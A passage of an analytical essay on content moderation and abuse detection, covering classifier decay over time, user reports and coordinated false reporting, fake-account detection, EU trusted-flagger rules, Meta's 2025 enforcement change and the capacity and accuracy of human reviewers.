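This is close to a plain average of the monthly scores. Over 24 months it was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep learning detector. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three but came last in the realistic test. DREBIN beat the deep learning detector for the first few months and then fell behind, so the better choice between them depends on how soon the defender can retrain.

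Even these results may be too favourable. The rules apply time order to the apps but not to their labels, and Pendlebury and colleagues deliberately used labels that had had time to settle. They also excluded apps that only one to three antivirus products had flagged, which made up about 13 per cent of the collection they drew on and were presumably among the hardest to classify.

The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time. *AndroTruth* (2025) found that assigning malware to known families was also much harder when test samples were newer than training samples.

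The rate of decline varies widely. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the EMBER detector scored 0.948 on files from the first months of a test period that began in June 2023 and 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. *Moirae* (2026) tested older methods on Android apps. One detector, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, was 92 per cent accurate on apps from 2017 but only 62 per cent on apps from 2021.

Moirae, a system of AI agents that needs no training on old malware, stayed at about 87 to 92 per cent throughout, although it detected only about 77 per cent of malware from 2021. That comparison may also have a time problem, because the AI models behind the system were presumably trained on material published after 2021, which could include descriptions of the malware in the test. Sorting the test apps by date does not remove that knowledge from the models.

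*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) concludes that errors in the time order of the data and in the share of malware invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) plans a stricter test. It uses only test weeks that are later than the training data, and adds a random split to show how much random splitting would inflate the results. Half of its test files are malware, so it also repeats the main analysis with more realistic shares, including one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones.

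## User reports as evidence and as a weapon

Random samples reveal a filter's mistakes slowly, but users often report them without being asked. A phisher can test a message on spare accounts for as long as the filter allows, but gains nothing until it reaches strangers, any of whom may complain. Stein and colleagues therefore counted user feedback as one of Facebook's two advantages over attackers. The other was that the company could see activity across the whole site and so tell what was normal.

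Stein and colleagues called feedback explicit when a user told Facebook about a problem by marking a message as spam or reporting an account. Implicit feedback came from things users did for their own reasons, such as deleting a post or refusing a friend request.

User reports were Facebook's most effective defence against malicious software on users' computers. The software sends messages from the owner's own computer and internet address, so the address checks that worked against phishers did not detect it. Facebook treated an account as infected when a basic classifier flagged many of its messages as suspicious and many of the owner's friends marked them as spam.

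Reports can also expose an attack unlike any in the training data. According to a talk summary from @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, Facebook looked for trends in user reports by region, method of attack, type of content and place on the site. It then fed the signs of any new attack back into its automated systems. A sudden run of reports about photo comments in one country may be informative even if each report is weak evidence.

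### Who sees the post

Whether anyone reports a post depends on who sees it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people watching a pirated boxing match are colluding with the pirate. Reporting the stream would only cut off their own viewing. Gilmer and colleagues describe a viewer of revenge porn as a neutral third party. That viewer might report the picture, but might also scroll past it, unaware that the person shown never agreed to its publication.

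The victim has the strongest reason to report a post but may never see it, for example if it appears in a private group. Phishing victims may see the message without realising there is anything to report.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest that user flags might make it possible to deploy a weak classifier, since people would correct its mistakes. Reports limit the damage from each mistake, but a better filter still reduces the total. If one viewer in 200 reports a violating post and the platform removes it after three reports, the post will reach 600 people on average. A filter that misses 200 of every 1,000 violating posts would then lead to 120,000 views of them, while one that misses 50 would lead to 30,000.

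There is hardly any limit on the pirated match, because almost nobody reports it. The limit comes too late for an intimate picture, because 600 people have already seen it by then. The suggestion works best for spam and crude trolling, where most viewers dislike the material and a single view does little harm.

### Refused friend requests

People who recognise a fake account can just refuse its friend request, so they have little reason to report it, and refusals are much more common than reports. *SybilFence* (2013) examined 12 fake Facebook accounts from the black market. The accounts looked real and had 837 friends in total, but each also had a significant number of friend requests that nobody had accepted. The researchers messaged all 174 friends of two of the accounts, and 16 of them unfriended the account. The researchers treat 16 as a low estimate of how many friends were real people,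 because others may have ignored the message.

A simple count of refused friend requests is a poor test for fake accounts. In *Friend or Faux*, Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) found that many fake accounts on Facebook, like many real ones, rarely or never had a request refused. Their program, SybilEdge, also takes into account who refused. Some people accept everyone, so their answers don't help identify fakes, while others are far more likely to accept a real person than a fake one.

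SybilEdge starts with the odds that any new account is fake and multiplies them, for each request, by

(chance that this person would give a fake account this answer) / (chance that this person would give a real account this answer)

A user might accept 80 per cent of requests from real accounts and 10 per cent of those from fakes. A refusal by that user then multiplies the odds that the sender is fake by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and an acceptance divides them by 8. If 5 per cent of new accounts are fake, one refusal raises the probability to 19 per cent and one acceptance lowers it to 0.7 per cent.

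The program makes a similar adjustment for which people an account approaches, because fakes and real users approach different people. This helps against an attacker who uses a few expendable accounts to find people who accept everyone, then uses the remaining accounts to approach only those people. Acceptances from such people carry little information, but a new account that favours them is suspicious.

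More than a third of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept friend requests from real accounts as from fake ones, or the reverse. Breuer and colleagues tested SybilEdge, a method for detecting fake accounts, on accounts that were less than a week old or had sent fewer than 50 requests. Given one fake and one real account that had each sent more than ten requests, SybilEdge rated the fake as more suspicious over 91 per cent of the time, compared with at most 77 per cent for the best older method and 50 per cent for random guessing. When the researchers reversed 30 per cent of the training labels at random, SybilEdge still scored above 80 per cent on accounts with more than 20 requests.

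Few platforms could easily copy the method, because it depends on Facebook's reliable labels for most of its active users. Facebook needed those labels to learn how each person treats fakes.

In the first quarter of 2019 Facebook disabled over 2.2 billion fake accounts, 99.8 per cent of them before any user had reported them. It caught the vast majority during sign-up or within minutes of it, when hardly anyone could have met them, so the high rate of automated removal is weak evidence that explicit reports matter little. The 99.8 per cent figure also excludes the fakes that survived and made friends, which still amounted to roughly 5 per cent of monthly active users.

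### Are some people better at spotting fakes?

If some users are especially good at recognising fakes, a platform could give their reports more weight. Freeman (2017), in *Can You Spot the Fakes?*, tested this idea on LinkedIn, using members' reports of fake profiles and their responses to connection requests. To count as skilled, a member had to do better than guessing and keep doing so on new cases.

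The second condition matters because people can score well by luck. If 100,000 people each judge five profiles by tossing a coin, about 3,125 will get all five right. A platform might mistake them for experts, but only about 98 of them would get the next five right.

Freeman found that some members are consistently good at spotting fake accounts, but they make up at most 2 or 3% of those who reported fakes and an even smaller share of those who rejected fakes' connection requests. A trusted group of these members would be too small to noticeably reduce spam.

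This is compatible with the result from Facebook. SybilEdge adds up many weak signals, so it does not need proof that any one person is skilled. The people whose answers help it may not be good judges of profiles, because someone who accepts requests only from people they know will refuse nearly every fake without looking for signs of fraud.

Later experiments also give little reason to rely on individual judgement. When researchers showed people fake profiles with deliberate flaws, 43 per cent accepted the connection request even in the conditions that aroused the most suspicion.

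Reporting a post is also harder because the user has to know the platform's rules. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag content, found that they often struggle to understand the categories on the reporting form and lack a clear idea of how platforms turn their published standards into decisions. A user can therefore sincerely report a post that breaks no rule, or report a bad post under the wrong category.

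Some reports are about quarrels rather than broken rules. In 2011, Facebook sometimes responded to a report about a friend by encouraging the two people to talk to each other.

### Counting reports

Suppose that 1 per cent of posts are violating and that a viewer is five times as likely to report a violating post as an allowed one. Each report multiplies the odds that the post is violating by five, so

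odds after n independent reports = (0.01 / 0.99) × 5ⁿ

One report raises the probability from 1 to 4.8 per cent. Two raise it to 20 per cent, three to 56 per cent and four to 86 per cent.

These figures hold only if the reporters decide independently. If three friends discuss a post and agree to report it, they have made one decision between them, and the probability should stay close to 4.8 per cent. If they report everything a certain politician posts, their reports are no evidence of whether a post breaks the rules, and the probability stays at 1 per cent.

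The formula also leaves out the people who saw the post and did not report it. Assume, as before, that one viewer in 200 reports a violating post, and that one in 1,000 reports an allowed one. The same three reports then mean very different things:

| Views | Reports expected if allowed | Reports expected if violating | Probability that a post with three reports is violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 46% |
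| 500 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 2.3% |

A harmless post with 3,000 views will collect three reports on average, so a platform that removes any post with three reports will remove many popular posts by mistake. It should look at reports per view instead, though a low rate suggests that a post is harmless only if its audience would have objected to a violation.

Facebook made a related mistake without any attacker being involved. It automatically disabled apps once negative feedback crossed a threshold. Vernal (2011), in *Using Feedback to Shape Distribution*, explained that a change to the system had given too much weight to certain kinds of feedback, so Facebook had wrongly disabled some apps. It restored them quickly, but many developers depended on those apps for their business.

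### Coordinated false reports

Deliberate false reports can weaken the evidence far more. Among 100,000 posts with 100 views each, at the rates above, about 12 violating posts and 15 allowed ones would receive exactly three reports. If organised groups then sent three false reports against one allowed post in every 1,000, about 99 more allowed posts would have three reports. The proportion of posts with three reports that broke the rules would fall from 46 per cent to about 10.

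Such campaigns have existed for as long as the buttons they rely on. Members of a conservative group called the Digg Patriots used a mailing list to coordinate votes against stories they disliked on Digg, a site where users' votes decided which news appeared on the front page. Their campaign became public in 2010. The following year, Facebook blocked links to J30Strike, a website about a British public sector strike, after users flagged it. It is less clear whether opponents had organised those reports.

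Later campaigns were more systematic. In 2020 Facebook removed a network in Pakistan that had encouraged mass reports against critics of Islam and the Pakistani government and used a browser extension to automate them. In December 2021 Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had targeted activists and other critics of the government, sometimes with thousands of complaints. Some of its members created accounts that impersonated their targets, then reported the real accounts as impersonators.

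In 2021, the news site Motherboard reported on a commercial market in which sellers offered to get people banned from Instagram for about $60. The advertisements do not prove that the service worked, but they suggest that customers believed it could.

In these cases the attacker wants a false positive. The attackers described earlier had to get their own material past the classifier, whereas a false reporter needs the platform to misjudge someone else's. Following the rules doesn't protect the target, and a platform that responds to reports by becoming stricter makes the attack more effective.

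### Weighing and limiting reports

Stein and colleagues describe how Facebook defended against manipulated feedback by giving reporters reputations and limiting how often an account could report. Reputations let the platform replace the common factor of five with a separate factor for each person. The factor might be ten for someone if reviewers upheld most of their past reports. It would be one for someone who reports good and bad posts alike, so their reports would leave the odds unchanged.

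Freeman's result limits how much a platform can gain from finding exceptionally good reporters. Finding bad ones may be easier, since someone who has sent 200 baseless reports has left plenty of evidence. A new account has no reporting history, so a cautious platform would give its reports little weight until reviewers had checked several.

Attackers can build a reputation too, by reporting obvious spam for a few weeks before falsely reporting an opponent. This takes time, which makes each account harder to replace. But weighting reports by reputation can backfire if the platform removes posts automatically after enough reports and counts every removal as a correct report. False reporters would then gain influence with each success, much as a filter trained on its own decisions learns to repeat its mistakes.

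A limit on reports per account stops one person from sending thousands, but it doesn't stop a group of a thousand people who each send one. To counter such a group, the platform has to look for connections between reporters, such as shared internet addresses or a history of reporting the same targets, and give linked reports less weight. Genuine reports can also arrive in a burst. If a newspaper writes about an abusive post, hundreds of readers may report it within an hour without coordinating.

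The safest use of a report is to send the post to a reviewer, so that false reports alone cannot remove it, however many there are. Attackers can still waste reviewers' time, and a reviewer who sees a borderline post many times has more chances to make a mistake. If each independent review has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly removing an allowed post, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one of 30 reviews will remove it. A platform can avoid these repeat reviews by keeping the first decision unless a new report adds information.

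Platforms also differ in how much they reveal about flags. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, flagged content can get a public label marking it as controversial, and users can then discuss it on a separate page. *Cleaning Up the Streets* found mixed support among users for prioritizing some people's flags over others'.

LinkedIn took a more secretive approach in 2026 with a button for reporting posts that seem to be AI-generated filler, or "AI slop". TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%* reports that the company does not disclose exactly how reports affect a post's reach and is concerned about people misusing them to harm others. But LinkedIn is adding a notice that tells authors when members have flagged their posts. This may help honest authors, but it may also help spammers learn which version of a post attracts fewer complaints.

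More than a million people clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button in its first two weeks, and views of content that LinkedIn classifies as AI slop fell by 40 per cent. According to TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, the company credits changes to its detection systems as well as user reports. Those changes may also have altered what LinkedIn counts as slop, which makes the 40 per cent fall hard to interpret. A click records only how a post seems to a reader, who usually cannot check who or what wrote it.

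### Notices and trusted flaggers in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some reports legal force. Under Article 16, services that store users' content must let anyone who considers material illegal report it electronically. The sender should explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location, and include a statement of good faith. The sender should normally provide a name and email address too, except in cases of child sexual abuse. The service must decide on the report without undue delay and tell the sender the outcome.

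If a notice clearly shows that material is illegal, without the need for detailed legal analysis, the service can no longer claim it did not know. It may lose its protection from liability if it leaves the material up. This gives platforms a reason to take notices seriously, but also to remove doubtful material.

People who report content usually have little recourse when a platform rejects their report. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) points out that appeal systems mostly serve the person whose post the platform restricted. The Act's complaint procedure, however, is also open to people who have sent a notice.

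Article 22 creates a category of trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices platforms must handle first. National regulators award the status to applicants that have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of the platforms and work accurately. The regulator assesses each organisation's competence directly, which avoids the difficulty Freeman found in inferring an individual user's competence from a handful of reports. The platform still decides whether the material is illegal.

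Trusted flaggers must publish a report at least once a year on how many notices they sent and how the platforms responded. If a platform finds that many of a flagger's notices are inaccurate or poorly supported, it must inform the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the flagger's status.

*There is literally zero funding* (2026), an interview study, suggests that a report's success depends heavily on its subject. One organisation that reports intellectual property breaches described "a very high success rate", but added that such cases are more clear-cut than political content. Another participant found platforms slow to delete accounts that specialise in linking to illegal material on other sites. A third said that disappearing Instagram posts are hard to report and to preserve as evidence.

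Official data on how many notices trusted flaggers send may be badly incomplete. The EU keeps a public database of the statements of reasons that platforms issue when they restrict content. When researchers showed participants the database's figures for trusted flaggers, several did not recognise their own work in them. One had sent dozens of reports but thought that fewer than ten were in the database.

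Part of the gap could arise because a notice that the platform rejects leads to no restriction and so creates no entry. Rejected notices would not explain missing entries for an organisation whose notices usually succeed. Some platforms may also record a removal under their own rules without mentioning the notice that prompted it. The database leaves out rejections, so nobody can use it alone to calculate the share of notices that platforms uphold.

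The Act also penalises misuse. Under Article 23, an online platform must warn anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable time. It must consider how many of the sender's notices were unfounded, what share of the total they made up, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the sender intended.

This penalty works against a persistent individual but is poorly suited to a crowd. If 1,000 people each send one false notice about the same journalist, none of them has done so frequently enough to be penalised. The penalty also covers only notices of illegal content and complaints about the platform's decisions, so an ordinary report that a post breaks the platform's own rules can fall outside it.

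### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would wait for somebody to report a less severe violation before acting on it. Its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta would also require more confidence before removing content automatically. At the same time it loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

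Meta's main reason was that its systems made too many mistakes. In December 2024 it removed millions of posts and other items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong.

Waiting for user reports can reduce wrongful removals. In the earlier example, the classifier correctly flagged 950 of the 1,000 attacks among 100,000 inputs and wrongly flagged 990 other inputs. Suppose that users report 10 per cent of violating posts and 2 per cent of allowed ones, whether or not the classifier flagged them. If the platform removes only posts flagged by both the classifier and a user, it removes 95 violating posts and about 20 allowed ones. Precision rises from 49 to 83 per cent, but nine-tenths of the violations the classifier found stay up.

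Reports also supply information that a classifier lacks. A nickname may be affectionate between friends and cruel from a classmate, and often only the person it refers to can tell the difference. Reports are therefore better suited to detecting bullying than to detecting, say, racist posts in a private group whose members all agree with them.

That second case was central to the critics' objections. If nobody in the group reports a post, Meta may never examine it, and elsewhere the people whom the posts attack have to report them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the changes could allow hundreds of millions more harmful posts a year. The estimate assumed that Meta would stop most of its proactive enforcement in the affected areas, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes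 hastily. It asked the company to assess whether less automated detection would affect countries unevenly, especially those in crisis.

In its first figures after the change, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Meta attributed the first increase to a surge of violating posts in March, and the second partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

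By the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was about three times its level before the change. Precision was just over 90 per cent, compared with the 80 to 90 per cent implied by Meta's estimate for December 2024. Both trends fit a platform that removes less and waits for reports, but world events and changes in measurement may also have affected the figures. Meta had also raised its thresholds for automatic removal and rewritten some of its rules, so the figures don't isolate the effect of waiting for reports. Keeping the old procedure for a random group of posts could have isolated it.

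## Paid reviewers: limited capacity, fallible judgement and automation

User reports, doubtful classifier scores and appeals mostly go to the same paid reviewers, who judge individual cases against the platform's rules. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers and about 60 billion posts a month in the second quarter of 2023, according to company figures that Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. If each reviewer judged one post a minute, eight hours a day and twenty days a month, together they would review 144 million posts a month, or about one in 400.

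### The review queue

Platforms commonly set two thresholds to decide which posts reviewers see. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, publishes those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a review queue. Reports and appeals also add cases to the queue. Since 2020 Facebook has ranked its queue by how fast a post is spreading, how serious the violation would be and how likely the post is to break the rules.

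A reviewer's decision removes or restores the post and may count against the account that published it. If the post contains a picture, the decision may also put the picture's hash on a list that blocks every copy. Meta has said that it trains its technology on every decision its reviewers make, so a mistake can affect posts the reviewer never saw.

Attackers can do damage just by filling the queue. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases an hour and cases arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

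1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 90 arrivals an hour, the review delay is six minutes. If an attacker adds nine more an hour, the delay rises to an hour, and from 100 arrivals an hour the queue grows without limit. The extra posts only have to score between the two thresholds, even if reviewers then reject them. Meanwhile, the advertisement the attacker cares about stays up longer because its review comes later. The labels also arrive later, which slows down a defender who relies on frequent retraining.

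Ranking the review queue by reach helps against a single popular post, but an attacker can spread a campaign over thousands of posts that each get few views and so stay near the bottom of the queue.

Some attacks also target the reviewer's judgement. MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta was using a language model to find advertisements that looked harmless but that it strongly suspected of covertly leading people to illegal content. A reviewer who sees only the advertisement may have no reason to reject it.

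### Eighty reviews a day

Miller and colleagues, whose malware experiment showed how much late labels lower detection, also used it to measure how much a small number of reviews improves detection. Without reviewers, their detector caught 72 per cent of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Ten reviews a day raised the detection rate to 77 per cent, and 80 a day raised it to 89 per cent.

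The first ten daily reviews added about half a percentage point each, and the next seventy about a sixth of a point each. Further reviews could have added little, because a detector trained with the final label for every file reached only 91 per cent. At eighty reviews a day, reviewers examined about one in fifteen of the files in the collection.

The gain depended on how the system chose files for review. Each week it went through these steps:

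1. If antivirus products already detected a file, the system labelled it malicious without a review. Such detections are usually right. Among files that the products scanned more than once, 29.6 per cent gained at least five detections over time and only 0.25 per cent lost that many.
2. The current model scored the remaining files, and the system labelled those above a high threshold as malicious too.
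3. The reviewer received the highest-scoring files that were left, up to the limit.
4. The system labelled everything else harmless.

Uncertainty sampling, the usual method in machine learning, would instead send the reviewer the files closest to the classifier's decision boundary. That makes sense when the reviewer is the only source of labels. Here every unreviewed file gets the label "harmless" by default, so a review corrects a label only when it finds malware. The best files to review are therefore the ones most likely to be malicious.

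When a reviewer found a suspicious file harmless, the system gave that verdict ten times the normal weight in training, because one correction would otherwise have had little effect among so many automatic labels. With 80 reviews a day, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the full method detected 17 percentage points more malware than uncertainty sampling.

Human review also helped the detector catch new attacks. The collection included 6,873 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. With 80 reviews a day, the detector caught 44 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and 32 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Those false positive rates were measured across all files, and they were twice as high on harmless files that no product had flagged when they first appeared.

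Miller and colleagues simulated the reviewer, without using a malware analyst, by revealing each file's final label. They then added errors. When the simulated reviewer recognised 90 per cent of malware and mislabelled 5 per cent of harmless files as malware, the system detected 82 per cent of malware, keeping ten of the seventeen percentage points that perfect reviews had added.

This is encouraging, but the simulated errors were random. A malware author who learns what analysts tend to trust can make them err on every variant of the same program. The extra weight on "harmless" verdicts would then help the attacker. An attacker could also use up the day's 80 reviews with near-identical files that score just below the threshold for automatic labelling. Miller and colleagues proposed grouping similar files to avoid duplicate reviews, but had not yet built this.

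*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013), a position paper by several of the same researchers, argued that human operators should do more than label examples. An analyst who recognises a new kind of malware may also know which older programs it descends from and which training examples have become misleading.

To make use of that knowledge, Kantchelian and colleagues recommended a separate classifier for each family of attacks, and a system that responds quickly when operators edit the training data. An analyst can then correct one classifier without disturbing the others. This isolation, as they call it, also keeps the other classifiers working if attackers corrupt the examples for one family. Adversarial drift includes changes that attackers make only to make later evasion easier, as Baqazi explains in *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, a set of course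 slides on the paper.

The argument is plausible, but the benefit of having an analyst reorganise the training data is harder to measure than that of labelling. Measuring it requires a real person, because researchers can't simulate the analyst with stored answers as they can a labeller.

### Which case to review

Researchers call the general problem learning to defer. A program must decide which cases to judge itself and which to pass to a person. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of the field, writes the loss on each case as

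the program's loss, if the program decides; the reviewer's loss, if it defers

A doubtful case should therefore not automatically go to a person. If the program misclassifies 20 per cent of posts in a certain slang and reviewers who don't know the slang misclassify 30 per cent, the program should classify those posts.

This formula leaves out the queue. Lykouris and Weng added it, in a model where each review delays the others. At most one new post arrives in each period. The program sees the post's type k, meaning the features it can extract, but not its cost c, which is the harm the post does in each period it stays up. The cost is negative if the post is worth keeping. The program then makes three decisions:

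- whether to keep the post up or remove it for now;
- whether to put it in the review queue;
- which of the waiting posts a reviewer should see next.

How long a review takes depends on the type of post and on how many reviewers are working. The reviewer sees the true cost and corrects the first decision if it was wrong. People view a post of type k for ℓ_k periods, so a review after that is useless.

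Without a review, the program has to treat all posts of a type alike. Its average loss per period is

r_k = the smaller of (average harm from keeping them all) and (average value lost by removing them all)

Leaving a post unreviewed therefore costs r_k × ℓ_k over its lifetime. An invented example shows why the most doubtful post may not be the best one to review:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
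| What the posts are like | Half do 1 unit of harm a day, half are worth 1 unit | A tenth do 30 units of harm a day, the rest are worth 2 units |
| Average harm per day | 0 | 1.2 |
| Best decision without review | Either | Remove |
| Daily loss without review | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Type A is exactly on the borderline, whereas removal is clearly better on average for type B. But removing every type B post takes down nine good posts for each bad one, so reviewing a type B post saves more than three times as much per day as reviewing a type A post. The order reverses if people view type A posts for ten days and type B posts for only one, because the savings are then 5 and 1.8. A rule with two thresholds on average harm would put type A first in both cases, which is wrong in the first. Such a rule works well if harm follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every type.

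Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to reviewers' workload. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm admits a post to the queue only if a weighted version of r_k × ℓ_k is greater than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The standard for admission therefore rises as the queue fills, and when the queue is short, reviewers also see posts that a fixed rule would have left to the program. The algorithm chooses the next post for review from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly reviewers can handle that type.

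Lykouris and Weng compare the algorithm with an idealised planner who has the same reviewing capacity but knows the arrivals and average losses in advance, and whose reviews happen without delay. With K types and a longest lifetime of ℓ_max, the algorithm's average loss per period exceeds the planner's by at most a constant times

√(K × ℓ_max)

If the program decides everything alone, or the platform relies only on reviewers, the excess can grow in proportion to ℓ_max. The algorithm's bound grows with the square root of ℓ_max, so when posts stay in circulation a hundred times as long, the bound grows tenfold, while the excess under the simpler policies can grow a hundredfold. No deterministic policy can do better than square-root growth in the worst case.

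Choosing a fair planner was difficult because the timing of reviews matters. Suppose all the posts arrive on Saturday, when nobody is working, and the reviewers return on Monday, after people have stopped looking at the posts. A planner that could use Monday's capacity on Saturday's posts would have no loss, although no real policy could have reviewed them in time. Lykouris and Weng therefore divide time into short windows and let their planner use capacity only within the same window.

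All this assumes that the program already knows the range of costs for each type. If it has to learn them from reviews, the bound gains a second term proportional to

K × ℓ_max / √T

apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of periods. This term halves whenever T quadruples.

Reviewing a post also has value for learning, because its label improves later decisions about similar posts. A common machine learning approach uses the most optimistic plausible estimate of what each review would save. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail because it still counts only the benefit for that post. Their algorithm keeps a separate place for posts whose labels would be most informative and sends them to reviewers first. Only one post can occupy that place at a time, so these posts cannot take over the queue. A further version predicts costs from features that different types of post share,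 which removes the dependence on the number of types.

The guarantee covers a flood of posts, because it allows arrivals and staffing to vary over time. But it requires the mix of costs within each type of post to stay the same, and attackers change that mix when they start hiding banned pictures in a type that used to be harmless. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right.

### How often people are right

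In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content.

*Social Turing Tests* (Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, 2013) measured how well people recognise fake accounts by showing them full profiles from Facebook and from Renren, then China's largest social network. Roughly half the profiles each person saw were fake. The "experts" were computer science professors and students, not professional moderators. Crowdsourcing workers, paid about one cent per profile, and a group of communications students in the United States judged the same material.

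Individual accuracy varied a great deal. Half of the Chinese experts were right at least 90 per cent of the time, while half of the Chinese and Indian crowd workers were right at most 65 per cent of the time. The researchers then took a vote on each profile and counted it as fake if at least half of a group thought so:

| Profiles | Judges | Real profiles called fake | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
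| Renren | Experts | 0% | 3% |
| | Crowd workers | 0% | 63% |
| Facebook, US | Experts | 0% | 9.4% |
| | Crowd workers | 2% | 18.7% |
| | Students | 2% | 6.25% |
| Facebook, India | Experts | 0% | 16% |
| | Crowd workers | 0% | 50% |

Voting nearly eliminated false accusations, but the crowd workers in China and India still missed at least half of the fakes. A majority vote helps only if most people would be right on their own. With five independent judges, the majority will spot a fake 94 per cent of the time if each judge has an 80 per cent chance of spotting it, but only 32 per cent of the time if each has a 40 per cent chance. An attacker who can make a profile that fools most people therefore benefits when the platform adds more judges. Since the workers rarely accused real users, requiring less than half the votes would probably have caught more fakes.

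Wang and colleagues' samples are too small to support their conclusion that such a system would not harm legitimate users. Even no mistakes on 100 real profiles is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would affect a great many people on a large network. The fakes may also have been easier to spot than average. Renren had already banned the fake accounts taken from its site, and the Facebook ones had disappeared within six weeks, probably because Facebook had caught them. The students outperformed the American experts by only one profile out of 32.

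Experts stayed accurate as they worked through 50 or 100 profiles. Crowd workers judged only ten or twelve, but they spent less time on each profile and made more mistakes as they went on. Platform reviewers may judge hundreds of cases a day, so attackers may benefit from reviewers' fatigue without causing it.

Unlike Freeman at LinkedIn, Wang and colleagues found it easy to pick out consistently accurate people. But Wang's participants knew that some profiles were fake and could study each one, while LinkedIn's members came across fakes by chance.

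### Agreement and "the same content"

Platforms often check reviewers by having two of them judge the same posts. The percentage of posts on which they agree can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose each reviewer flags 5 per cent of posts and they agree on 95 per cent. Each flags half of the remaining 5 per cent, so they both flag only 2.5 per cent of all posts. Each reviewer would therefore leave up half of the posts that the other would remove.

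A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who flagged 5 per cent of posts at random would agree 90.5 per cent of the time. The kappa in this example is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Majority votes hide such differences, which can make a classifier look better. In 2021 Mitchell Gordon and co-authors tested a classifier of toxic comments against the judgements of individual crowd workers instead of the majority. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Trained reviewers with a detailed rulebook should agree more often than crowd workers, but when two reviewers give the same post different labels, no classifier can match both.

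Gilmer and colleagues asked what makes two pictures count as the same. The question is harder when reviewers disagree, because the same file can receive different verdicts. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of approving a certain banned picture, an attacker who gets it in front of ten different reviewers has a 65 per cent chance of at least one approval. This is the test set attack with people in place of the classifier. Hash matching prevents it for exact copies by applying the first verdict to all of them, even if that verdict was wrong.

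For altered copies, the reason behind the verdict matters too. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether a fake profile's basic information, photographs or messages had made them suspicious. They measured the overlap between two people's reasons by dividing the number of reasons they shared by the total number of different reasons they gave. For half of the fake profiles, the average overlap was 0.5 or less, and among the Chinese crowd workers it was 0.4 or less.

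Reviewers who agree that an account is fake may have different reasons, and so may disagree about the next version of it. If the attacker replaces the photographs, a reviewer who objected to them may consider the new version harmless, while one who objected to the messages will recognise it as the same account. The label "violating" does not record which part the attacker would have to change, so a platform that wants to recognise the payload in a new form needs reviewers to record their reasons.

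### When reviewers went home in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to send most of their reviewers home, and many could not do their usual work there. This was a rare chance to see what reviewers contribute. YouTube let its classifiers remove more videos without human review. Its published figures changed as follows:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
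| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals nearly doubled and reinstatements nearly quadrupled, so reinstated videos rose from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of all removals. People appealed against slightly under 3 per cent of removals in both periods, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The true share of mistakes was probably higher, because many people whose videos YouTube wrongly removed would not have appealed.

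YouTube chose to accept lower accuracy to avoid leaving harmful videos up, particularly for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. In September it said it was bringing back more human review.

At Facebook, the effect depended on the type of content. The company relied heavily on people to judge posts about suicide and self-harm, and it gave much of this work to employees because contractors could not do it at home. Between the first and second quarters, the number of these posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook and from 1.3 million to about 275,000 on Instagram. Instagram's figure rose back to about 1.3 million in the third quarter, when more reviewers returned. By contrast, the number of hate speech posts the company acted on at Facebook rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, as it extended its automated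 detection to more languages.

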